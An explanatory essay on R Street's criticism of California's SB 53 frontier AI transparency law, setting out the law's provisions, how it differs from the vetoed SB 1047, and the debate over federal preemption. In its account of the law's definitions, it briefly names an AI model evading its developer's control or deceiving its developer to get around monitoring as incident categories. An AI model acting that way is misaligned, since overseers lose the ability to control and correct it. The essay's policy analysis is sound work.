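# R Street's critique of SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law

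## What does SB 53 require, and who are its critics at R Street?

Writers at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticised SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, as one state's attempt to set rules for the whole country. They wanted Congress to override it and similar state laws. The strength of their criticism depends partly on what the law requires, whom it covers, and how much it differs from a stricter California bill that failed a year earlier.

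### The law as signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. This made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Assembly had passed the bill 59 to 7, and the Senate had accepted the Assembly's version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

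The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) assigns duties to AI developers based on training compute and revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law therefore places some duties on every developer above the computing threshold, including start-ups, and none on companies below it, regardless of their revenue.

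The law's central concept is "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
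- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes drops in a company's share value and information that is already public in much the same form. It also does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or job losses, which are the subjects of many other state AI bills.

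Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer can comply by including this information in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often release with a model.

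Every frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The list of incidents is narrow, so most near misses would go unreported. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

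The whistleblower rules also apply to all frontier developers, but they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent these employees from telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

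SB 53 requires more of large frontier developers. Each must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, responds when a model reaches them, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Its transparency reports must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Finally, it must run an anonymous internal channel for employees to raise concerns.

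The legislature left the content of the framework to the companies. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September. But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the state can enforce promises that would otherwise be voluntary. Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for a 60-day period for companies to correct mistakes.

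The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

### SB 1047, the veto and the working group

SB 53 succeeds SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024. The two bills share a computing threshold, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On most other points, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went much further.

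| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown capability | Mandatory before training begins | No requirement |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Permitted, with a published report |
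| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New state agency | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
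| Damages | The Attorney General could seek them, including punitive damages | No provision |
| Data-centre operators | Had to identify customers able to train a covered model | No duties |

SB 53 and SB 1047 differ in the size of their penalties and, more importantly, in what they penalize. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable disasters. A court could have considered whether a company's safeguards were good enough and compared them with its competitors' safeguards. SB 53 contains no such duty of care. To win a penalty, the Attorney General must show a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a breach of the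 company's own framework, but does not have to argue that the model was unsafe.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor, SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He remained open to state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

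The first of these objections applies almost as well to SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the law's definitions need to change, but only the legislature can change them.

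The two bills did differ in the evidence behind them. After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, he instructed it to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. It argued for transparency by citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also favoured combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to risks that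 involve no violation of existing law.

SB 53 follows most of this advice, with two notable exceptions. The working group stressed independent evaluation, but the September amendments removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The group also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, since a small company can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shown. The business groups quoted that passage against the $500 million revenue test. Their point about safety is fair, but acting on it would widen the law's reach, and critics who worry about burdens on small companies would want the opposite.

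### R Street and permissionless innovation

Former employees of the Heartland Institute founded the R Street Institute in 2012. *About R Street* describes its mission as supporting "free markets and limited, effective government", and the institute accepts no government funding. Its main writer on AI legislation is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow who previously worked at the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. He wrote some of the relevant pieces with Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law.

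Thierer held his view of technology policy well before SB 53. His March 2023 R Street Institute study, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, presents lawmakers with a choice between two defaults. Under the "precautionary principle", developers must satisfy the authorities that a new system is safe before they proceed. Under "permissionless innovation", developers may build and release what they like, and the law responds to any harms that follow. Thierer prefers the second. In R Street's *Weekend Interview* of March 2025, he dismissed the first as a "mother, may I" approach.

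Thierer (2024), in *Thierer Testimony*, told a House committee that American policymakers in the 1990s allowed digital technologies to be "born free" and dealt with concerns later through flexible rules and consultation. Thierer credits that choice with the success of the American internet industry. For harms that do occur, Thierer relies on laws that apply to everyone. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025), given to a House subcommittee on 18 September 2025, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, cites the Massachusetts Attorney General's statement that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws already cover AI systems.

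This reasoning is most persuasive for limited, reparable harms, such as a discriminatory lending decision that a court can correct, and harder to apply to an event that kills dozens of people. Newsom disagreed with it on this point in his veto message, which was otherwise sympathetic to industry, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The Assembly committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, which warns that precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities advance suddenly.

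SB 53 falls between the two approaches Thierer contrasts, precaution and responding to harm after it occurs. Companies don't need California's permission to train or release a model under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases outright. But SB 53 does impose duties before any harm has occurred. Thierer accepted in the 2023 study that some safeguards will be necessary, and he suggested in the 2025 testimony that Congress might consider "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements. The dispute over SB 53 is therefore largely about which government should write such rules.

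### Preemption and the moratorium vote

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject or pass rules that override conflicting state rules. Congress seldom excludes states from a whole policy area. It usually divides responsibility with them or lets federal and state regulation overlap, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in a review of how the United States governed earlier technologies. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. It likewise overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

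A moratorium is a blunter form of preemption because it can stop states from enforcing their laws for a set period without replacing them with a federal standard. In 2025, the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in H.R. 1, the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have applied to cities and counties as well as states (Frazier and Thierer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, June 2025).

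The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1, according to The New Republic. In City Journal (2025) on 25 July, Thierer complained that the decision had "cleared the way" for Democratic-led states to press ahead. He named California and New York as the two that wanted to regulate frontier models beyond their own borders. Earlier that month, SB 53 had passed two Assembly committees with no votes against it.

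## What did R Street say about SB 53, and which version was it describing?

R Street's writers said little about SB 53 itself. Between July and October 2025, they named it in two opinion pieces and criticised state rules on frontier models, without naming the bill, in another article and in testimony to Congress. Senator Wiener amended the bill heavily during those months. The writers' most specific objection was that nobody could tell which companies the bill covered. This objection misdescribed the bill's text at the time, and the September amendments removed the provision it was based on.

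### How the bill changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Senate voted 37 to 0 to pass an early version, which covered whistleblowers and the CalCompute computing cluster. On 8 July Wiener added the transparency duties that became the core of the law. He agreed to further changes at an Assembly committee hearing on 16 July, and narrowed the bill again on 5 September. Analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from July and September show how much the text changed.

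| | 8 July text | After the July committee amendments | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Models covered | All of a covered developer's foundation models, unless it explains why some pose no material catastrophic risk | The same | Only models above 10^26 operations |
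| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | By the Attorney General, from 2027 | The same | By the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summary to the state |

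The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the September amendments responded to complaints from the bill's opponents. Besides the changes in the table, the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading the public. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

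R Street published its July and August articles while the bill still contained audits, a $10 million fine and a role for the Attorney General in deciding its scope. The House testimony of 18 September and the October column came after amendments had removed all three.

### What each text said

Thierer's City Journal article of 25 July, which R Street republished as *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, does not name SB 53. He wrote that California and New York wanted to regulate frontier models "in an extraterritorial manner, citing amorphous safety concerns". The California bill he meant was almost certainly SB 53.

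"Amorphous" is a harsh word for a bill that set casualty and dollar thresholds and listed four dangerous capabilities, but other critics had made the same complaint more carefully. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the Assembly committee that the July text used three overlapping terms: catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability. They also objected that a dangerous capability included assisting in a cyberattack, which ordinary software can do, and that the harm could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. The September text merged dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, limited the cyberattack clause to attacks without meaningful human oversight, and required the harm to arise from a single incident. The charge of vagueness was therefore stronger against the July text than against the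 bill that passed.

Frazier and Thierer gave SB 53 one paragraph in *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, published in the magazine Governing on 28 August. They described the duty to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports, and noted that proponents called the bill "light touch". They then cited a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that the bill suffered from "scope creep". Most of their detailed criticism of California concerned Assembly Bill 1018, on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, which they called probably the most far-reaching of the state's AI bills.

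In written testimony dated 18 September, Thierer asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models but did not name SB 53 in the text or notes. The transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) shows that Thierer did not mention the bill aloud either, though two members of Congress asked other witnesses about it. When a third member asked about federal standards for frontier models, Thierer complained that many states were trying to impose "a very technocratic type of design on artificial intelligence models". That does not describe SB 53, which had passed five days earlier and let each company decide what its own safety framework would contain.

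The fullest description of SB 53 in these texts is in the October column *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* by Steven Greenhut, another R Street writer. Greenhut opened with two paragraphs on the new law, then disclosed that ChatGPT had written most of them and added, "I can't take issue with its summary." According to those paragraphs, the law required disclosure and did not impose broad bans, but its transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and create heavy compliance burdens. The summary also included some critics' view that the law punished paperwork failures instead of harmful outcomes.

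The worry about secrets fits the July text better than the law Newsom signed. In July the bill required developers to describe their cybersecurity practices "in specific detail", which the Chamber of Commerce compared to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras. The final law requires a description of the company's general approach and summaries of its risk assessments. Both versions let companies redact trade secrets and security information if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. The Chamber of Progress argued that even the explanation might reveal sensitive information, but Greenhut's column does not mention redaction.

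The paperwork criticism is more accurate, since the state can fine a large developer for a missing document without proving that anyone was hurt. An analyst for the Chamber of Progress had already made the same point, writing that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as quoted in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. Greenhut did not develop the older disagreement between Thierer's approach and the legislature's over whether a law aimed at disasters should wait for tangible harm before it penalises anyone.

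### Could anyone tell who was a "large developer"?

In the August article, Frazier and Thierer argued that SB 53 would reach beyond frontier models to all "large developers". They said the bill did not define that term: "Who qualifies as a large developer? Not clear!" They added that the Attorney General would "figure it out down the road".

The bill did contain a definition, which in the 8 July text covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, published by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported this threshold and noted that the bill had no dollar threshold. The July committee amendments added one of $100 million in annual revenue. The software trade group BSA, which also wanted the bill changed, described both conditions in a letter dated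 21 August, a week before the Governing article appeared.

Frazier and Thierer had a source for the definition at hand, since their quotation about the bill's duties comes from the opening summary of the Assembly committee's July analysis. That summary also includes the $100 million revenue condition and the reason for it, which was to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

R Street's claim about the Attorney General was partly right. From 2027, the July text allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation. Any new definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier", and the Attorney General had to consider whether a company could determine its status before it began training. Covering smaller developers would have required another law. If the Attorney General issued no regulation, the original definition would stay in force. A company could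 therefore have known whether the law covered it in 2026, but could not have been certain about later years. The Chamber of Commerce made the better argument, that no Attorney General should have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom the law covers.

Frazier and Thierer had a sound point about frontier models, because under the July text a company with one model above the computing threshold also had duties for its less powerful foundation models, unless it justified leaving them out of its safety protocol. BSA likewise objected that the bill regulated foundation models broadly instead of focusing on risky uses. The September amendments partly met this objection by excluding every model below the threshold.

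The Chamber of Progress was a weak authority on the bill's scope. The committee printed a letter from the group in July, but it does not contain the phrase "scope creep", so Frazier and Thierer may have taken the phrase from another of the group's publications. In the letter, the group objects to the definition of catastrophic risk, to planning for far-fetched misuse and to the disclosure of sensitive information. It also attacks a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the 8 July text did not contain. SB 1047 had used a test of that kind, and the group may have been working from an older draft of SB 53. After the bill had shrunk, the group still spoke of "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship, according to IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*.

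Under the September text, only the legislature could change the definition. "The Attorney General will no longer have the authority to issue regulations," Wiener told fellow legislators, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

Thierer did not return to the subject in his testimony, nor did Greenhut in his column. Thierer listed the August article twice in the written testimony, in a note and in a reading list, without mentioning that the definition had changed. He criticized unclear definitions in state AI bills, but his examples were phrases such as "high risk" AI and "consequential decision", which come from laws on algorithmic discrimination and are not among SB 53's tests for coverage.

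Frazier came closest to revisiting the point at the House hearing. Asked what there was to like in SB 53, Frazier praised its call for officials to revisit definitions frequently "to make sure they are working as intended". Three weeks earlier, Frazier and Thierer had described later revision by an official as a defect. The two positions are compatible if Frazier objected only to the Attorney General making the change alone, but neither the article nor the testimony draws that distinction.

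*More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, also criticized parts of the bill, but it correctly explained that the bill applied only to developers above a revenue threshold. Its objection concerned legal privilege. If lawyers' summaries of anonymous complaints could later surface in lawsuits, it argued, companies would write them to protect themselves rather than to improve safety. Legislators could have addressed this objection with a short amendment.

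### The $6,000 privacy policy

The August article's example of the burden on small firms comes from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. Frazier and Thierer wrote that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, while a start-up may have about $55,000 a month to run on. Frazier repeated the figures at the House hearing and attributed them to research by Engine and the University of Michigan's public policy school.

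One such change would take about 11% of the firm's resources for a month, a serious expense, but the firm is far too small for SB 53 to apply to it. Its $55,000 a month comes to $660,000 a year. Even if all of that were revenue, the $100 million threshold in the bill at the time was about 150 times higher, and the $500 million threshold in the final law is more than 750 times higher. The final law places lighter duties on developers with less revenue, but only if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The 8 July text described companies at that level as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models, far more than this firm's entire budget.

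A small company could come near the threshold more cheaply by adapting a very large model that another company had trained and released. The July amendments left some doubt about whether the law would cover such a company, because they counted the computing used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. The revenue condition would still have excluded a start-up. Under the September text, a "frontier developer" must itself use, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which removed the doubt for smaller firms as well.

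Frazier and Thierer argued that small burdens add up, and that if "even a handful of California's bills" passed, or a few other states copied them, start-ups would spend their money on compliance. They did not claim that SB 53 alone would cost a start-up $6,000. Their concern is reasonable for laws that apply to small firms, which might have included AB 1018. It does not apply to SB 53, which imposes no duties on start-ups and so adds nothing to their compliance costs. Copies in other states would not add to those costs either if they kept similar thresholds. New York's bill, for instance, applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, according to MultiState. Start-ups might still pay indirectly if large developers raised their prices to cover compliance, but the article does not make that argument or estimate the cost.

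In the same article, R Street asks Congress to tailor requirements to firm size so that rules "scale with the resources of those subject to them". SB 53 already did this when the article appeared, and the September amendments went further by raising the revenue threshold fivefold.

The other cost evidence has similar problems. The article's warning that costs could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year is about local agencies' spending under AB 1018. In his testimony, Thierer cites *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, an essay of 9 September by the economist Will Rinehart, to support the claim that state rules could cost more than Europe's. He gives neither the bill's number nor Rinehart's figure. California had almost 50 AI bills pending at the time, so the citation does not establish a cost for SB 53. None of these texts estimates the cost of complying with SB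 53.

### What R Street's writers conceded

None of the four texts says that SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047, or compares the two bills at all. The committee analysis that Frazier and Thierer quoted does make the comparison, in the sentence just before their quotation, which begins, "Narrower than its predecessor, SB 53 takes a light-touch approach". Their article attributes "light touch" to the bill's proponents and leaves out the comparison.

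At the hearing, Frazier, who does not work for R Street, called SB 53 "the least bad option" among state bills on AI development, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. Frazier praised its whistleblower protections and described the disclosures it required from AI companies as a very positive step, but preferred that Congress adopt both. This was much more favorable than what Frazier and Thierer had published three weeks before. The September amendments may explain some of the difference, but the August text already included whistleblower protections and public disclosures. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican who doubted that the state legislature was competent to regulate AI, also found "some decent ideas" in the bill, naming incident reporting and transparency about safety protocols.

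Thierer made a smaller concession at the same hearing. Representative Ted Lieu pointed out that the moratorium had failed and asked what Congress should regulate instead. Thierer replied that federal law could build on "ideas that have already been percolating at the State level, including in California". This fit the written testimony, which had allowed for federal transparency rules. But Thierer did not say which of California's dozens of AI bills contained ideas worth borrowing.

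Greenhut made a broader concession about the AI bills in the session that had just ended, writing that "most are manageable for the industry" and that Newsom had vetoed the worst. Greenhut's example of a bad bill was AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to chatbots. Greenhut did not say whether SB 53 was among the manageable bills, and warned that new laws "often suffocate ideas a little at a time".

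Other observers sympathetic to the industry were more direct about how SB 53 differed from SB 1047. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer for *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that SB 53 had a roughly 75% chance of becoming law by the end of September. The article described SB 53 as much weaker than its predecessor and reported that technology companies were opposing it more quietly. The Reason Foundation, also a free-market think tank, remained generally suspicious of regulation, but after the signing its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* called the law a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. It added that the law's value would depend on how the state carried it out.

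## Why did R Street want Congress to override state frontier AI laws, and does the argument hold?

R Street's fullest case for federal preemption is Thierer's written testimony to the House in September 2025. His argument is strongest against state laws that would change how companies train their models, and weaker against SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. He also leaves open whether any binding rules would remain if Congress overrode the states.

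### The argument and the plan

Thierer asked Congress to adopt a national framework for AI and to stop states from regulating frontier models. His case makes five separate claims:

- One or two large states can set rules for the whole country, because companies end up following the strictest standard everywhere.
- State rules on frontier models cost more than any local benefit they bring.
- State officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have.
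- Differing state rules weaken the United States in its competition with China.
- States can already punish harmful uses of AI under laws that apply to everyone.

The claim about existing law matters because, if it is right, the public would lose little when states stopped regulating frontier models.

Under Thierer's plan, Congress would expressly preempt state regulation of frontier labs and models. NIST, the federal standards agency, and CAISI, its centre for AI standards and testing, would oversee frontier safety and security, and Congress could give them more authority and money. Congress would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments intended to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A standing working group under NIST and CAISI would try to reconcile definitions in areas where states could still legislate, such as child safety.

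States would still regulate how people use AI. They could enforce their general laws and set rules for AI in policing, schools and elections. Thierer conceded that Congress might also leave them some role in regulating AI development.

Thierer was open to federal transparency rules and wrote that Congress could also consider "tailored liability rules" if they passed a strict cost-benefit test. But in his plan, preemption is essential while new federal safety rules are optional, and most of his critics focused on that difference.

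### Can California regulate the whole country?

Thierer's first claim describes what scholars call the California effect, in which companies apply California's rules nationwide because they will not leave its market or build a separate product for it. Car emissions are the classic example. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), California set the first American limits in the 1960s, and carmakers began asking for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits. Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver. Carmakers found two standards tolerable, but not more.

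The effect should be stronger for frontier AI, because a company can build two versions of a car more easily than two versions of a frontier model. "Anthropic doesn't train its models 50 times over for each State", Frazier said at the September hearing, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. If California forced a company to change a model, people in Ohio would get the changed model too.

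This raises a question of consent, regardless of how much a law costs. Residents of other states cannot vote for California's legislators. Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that such laws put Americans under legislators "over which they have no control". He and Thierer made a similar complaint in late 2025 in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, which warned that without federal action, large Democratic-led states would "impose their will on the rest of the nation".

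Both sides at the hearing cited Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, used the passage to defend state experiments. Frazier pointed to the end of the passage, where Brandeis wrote that such experiments should pose no risk to the rest of the country.

SB 53 does reach beyond California, but Thierer's claim about costs is harder to support. He gave no estimate of what state frontier rules would cost other states, and he weighed their costs only against "local benefits." If SB 53 helped prevent a major cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, people across the country would benefit. Anyone can also read the safety frameworks it requires companies to publish. Congress should count those benefits when it decides whether to override the law.

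Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest a stricter test, under which Congress should override a single state's rule only if it is unusual, substantively flawed, and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Their model case is Vermont's law on labels for genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it. SB 53 was unusual when Newsom signed it, and it already applied to the country's leading developers. But it is much more doubtful that the law was flawed, since Frazier himself had called it the least bad state bill of its kind.

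Thierer's fear of one dominant state is also hard to reconcile with his fear of a patchwork. If every company followed California's rules everywhere, the country would have a single standard, though it would not have chosen that standard. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* reports his view that companies faced the "worst of both worlds", which would be true if several large states adopted rules that conflicted or added to one another. Representative Ted Lieu described such a case at the hearing, in which one state might require no testing, another might require tests in 27 areas and a third in 35. Richards agreed that a company with a single model would find this "very challenging".

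### The Commerce Clause

Thierer also made a constitutional argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this inference the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts nearly always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, but they apply a more lenient test to laws that treat all businesses alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they strike down such a law only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Thierer referred to this test when he told Congress that state laws may be unconstitutional if their burdens on interstate commerce "substantially outweigh their in-state benefits".

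Opponents of state laws used to argue more broadly that a law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected this as a general rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, or from their offspring. Most of the pork eaten in California came from other states, so out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. All nine justices agreed that effects outside California did not automatically make the law invalid, and five voted to dismiss the farmers' challenge. The justices disagreed about how to apply the balancing test, but six kept it. An AI company could therefore still sue, but it would have to show that California's law imposed an excessive burden, not merely that it affected the company's business elsewhere.

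Frazier argues that *Ross* should not protect state rules on frontier models. He reasons that farmers can build separate pens for pigs sold in California, but that training a second frontier model is a "billion dollar undertaking". The distinction makes sense for a law that changes how models are trained, as SB 1047's shutdown requirement might have done.

The dormant Commerce Clause is a weak objection to SB 53, which doesn't require any change to a training run. A company can write one safety framework and use it in every state. California's pork law made producers change their buildings or give up Californian customers, and the Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of their case. SB 53 also treats a developer from Texas the same as one from San Francisco. A company's challenge would therefore probably fail unless it could show unexpectedly high costs.

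Congress can override a state law even if it is constitutional, so Thierer's plan does not require state AI laws to be unconstitutional. He urged Congress not to wait for the courts. Frazier went further and asked Congress to give people in other states more ways to challenge AI rules that reach beyond a state's borders.

### Expertise, China and existing law

Fu and Phillips-Robins disagree with Thierer on other points but support his claim about expertise. They expect federal agencies to attract technical staff more easily than states can. They also conclude that the case for federal regulation is strongest in model development, particularly where models might help someone build chemical or biological weapons.

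Thierer's source for the claim, however, was a June 2024 article by Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein that attacked SB 1047. SB 53 requires less expertise from the state because it imposes no duty of reasonable care. Officials still need some technical skill to recognise when a company has broken its own framework or to use the confidential risk summaries they receive.

Classified intelligence is a better reason for federal involvement, since neither California nor most developers will know what the intelligence agencies know about foreign weapons programmes. But CAISI can test models for weapons-related dangers while SB 53 remains in force. CAISI's capacity is also a problem. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, told the hearing that the Trump administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and that she didn't see how the agency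 could do the work Congress expected of it.

Thierer argued that a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China. Frazier and Thierer had made a version of this argument in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), and New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez and several other state legislators had already answered it in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. They said that compliance costs were trivial for trillion-dollar companies and that Frazier and Thierer had not tried to estimate them. They added that China regulated AI more heavily at the national level than the United States did, yet was catching up.

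Their point about cost is strong, especially for a disclosure law that puts its main duties on very large companies. The comparison with China is less useful. It suggests that regulation need not stop progress, but China's rules are national, so they don't show that fifty sets of rules would be harmless. Representative Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, made a different objection in *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption* (2025), arguing that protecting Americans and their data would make American products more competitive.

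In support of that view, Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, credited states with the first rules on online privacy policies and on notifying customers of data breaches. Silicon Valley grew enormously under those laws, and Richards argued that they helped by making people willing to trust the internet. The growth counts against the idea that state rules routinely cripple a national technology industry, though it doesn't prove that the laws helped.

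National security can also justify much stricter federal regulation than Thierer wants. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, agree that Congress rather than the states should act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. But they want Congress to take "decisive action" to control AI.

Thierer relies on existing state law, but Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, warned that a broadly worded preemption law could also block ordinary lawsuits by people injured by AI products. Johnson cited *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices covered injury lawsuits too. Thierer's testimony lists the same medical device provision among its precedents for preemption. He told the hearing he wanted general laws to survive.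 Congress could protect them with an explicit exemption.

Exempting general consumer protection and discrimination laws from the federal override would preserve remedies for people already harmed by AI, but those laws contain no equivalent of SB 53's duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

### What would replace the state laws?

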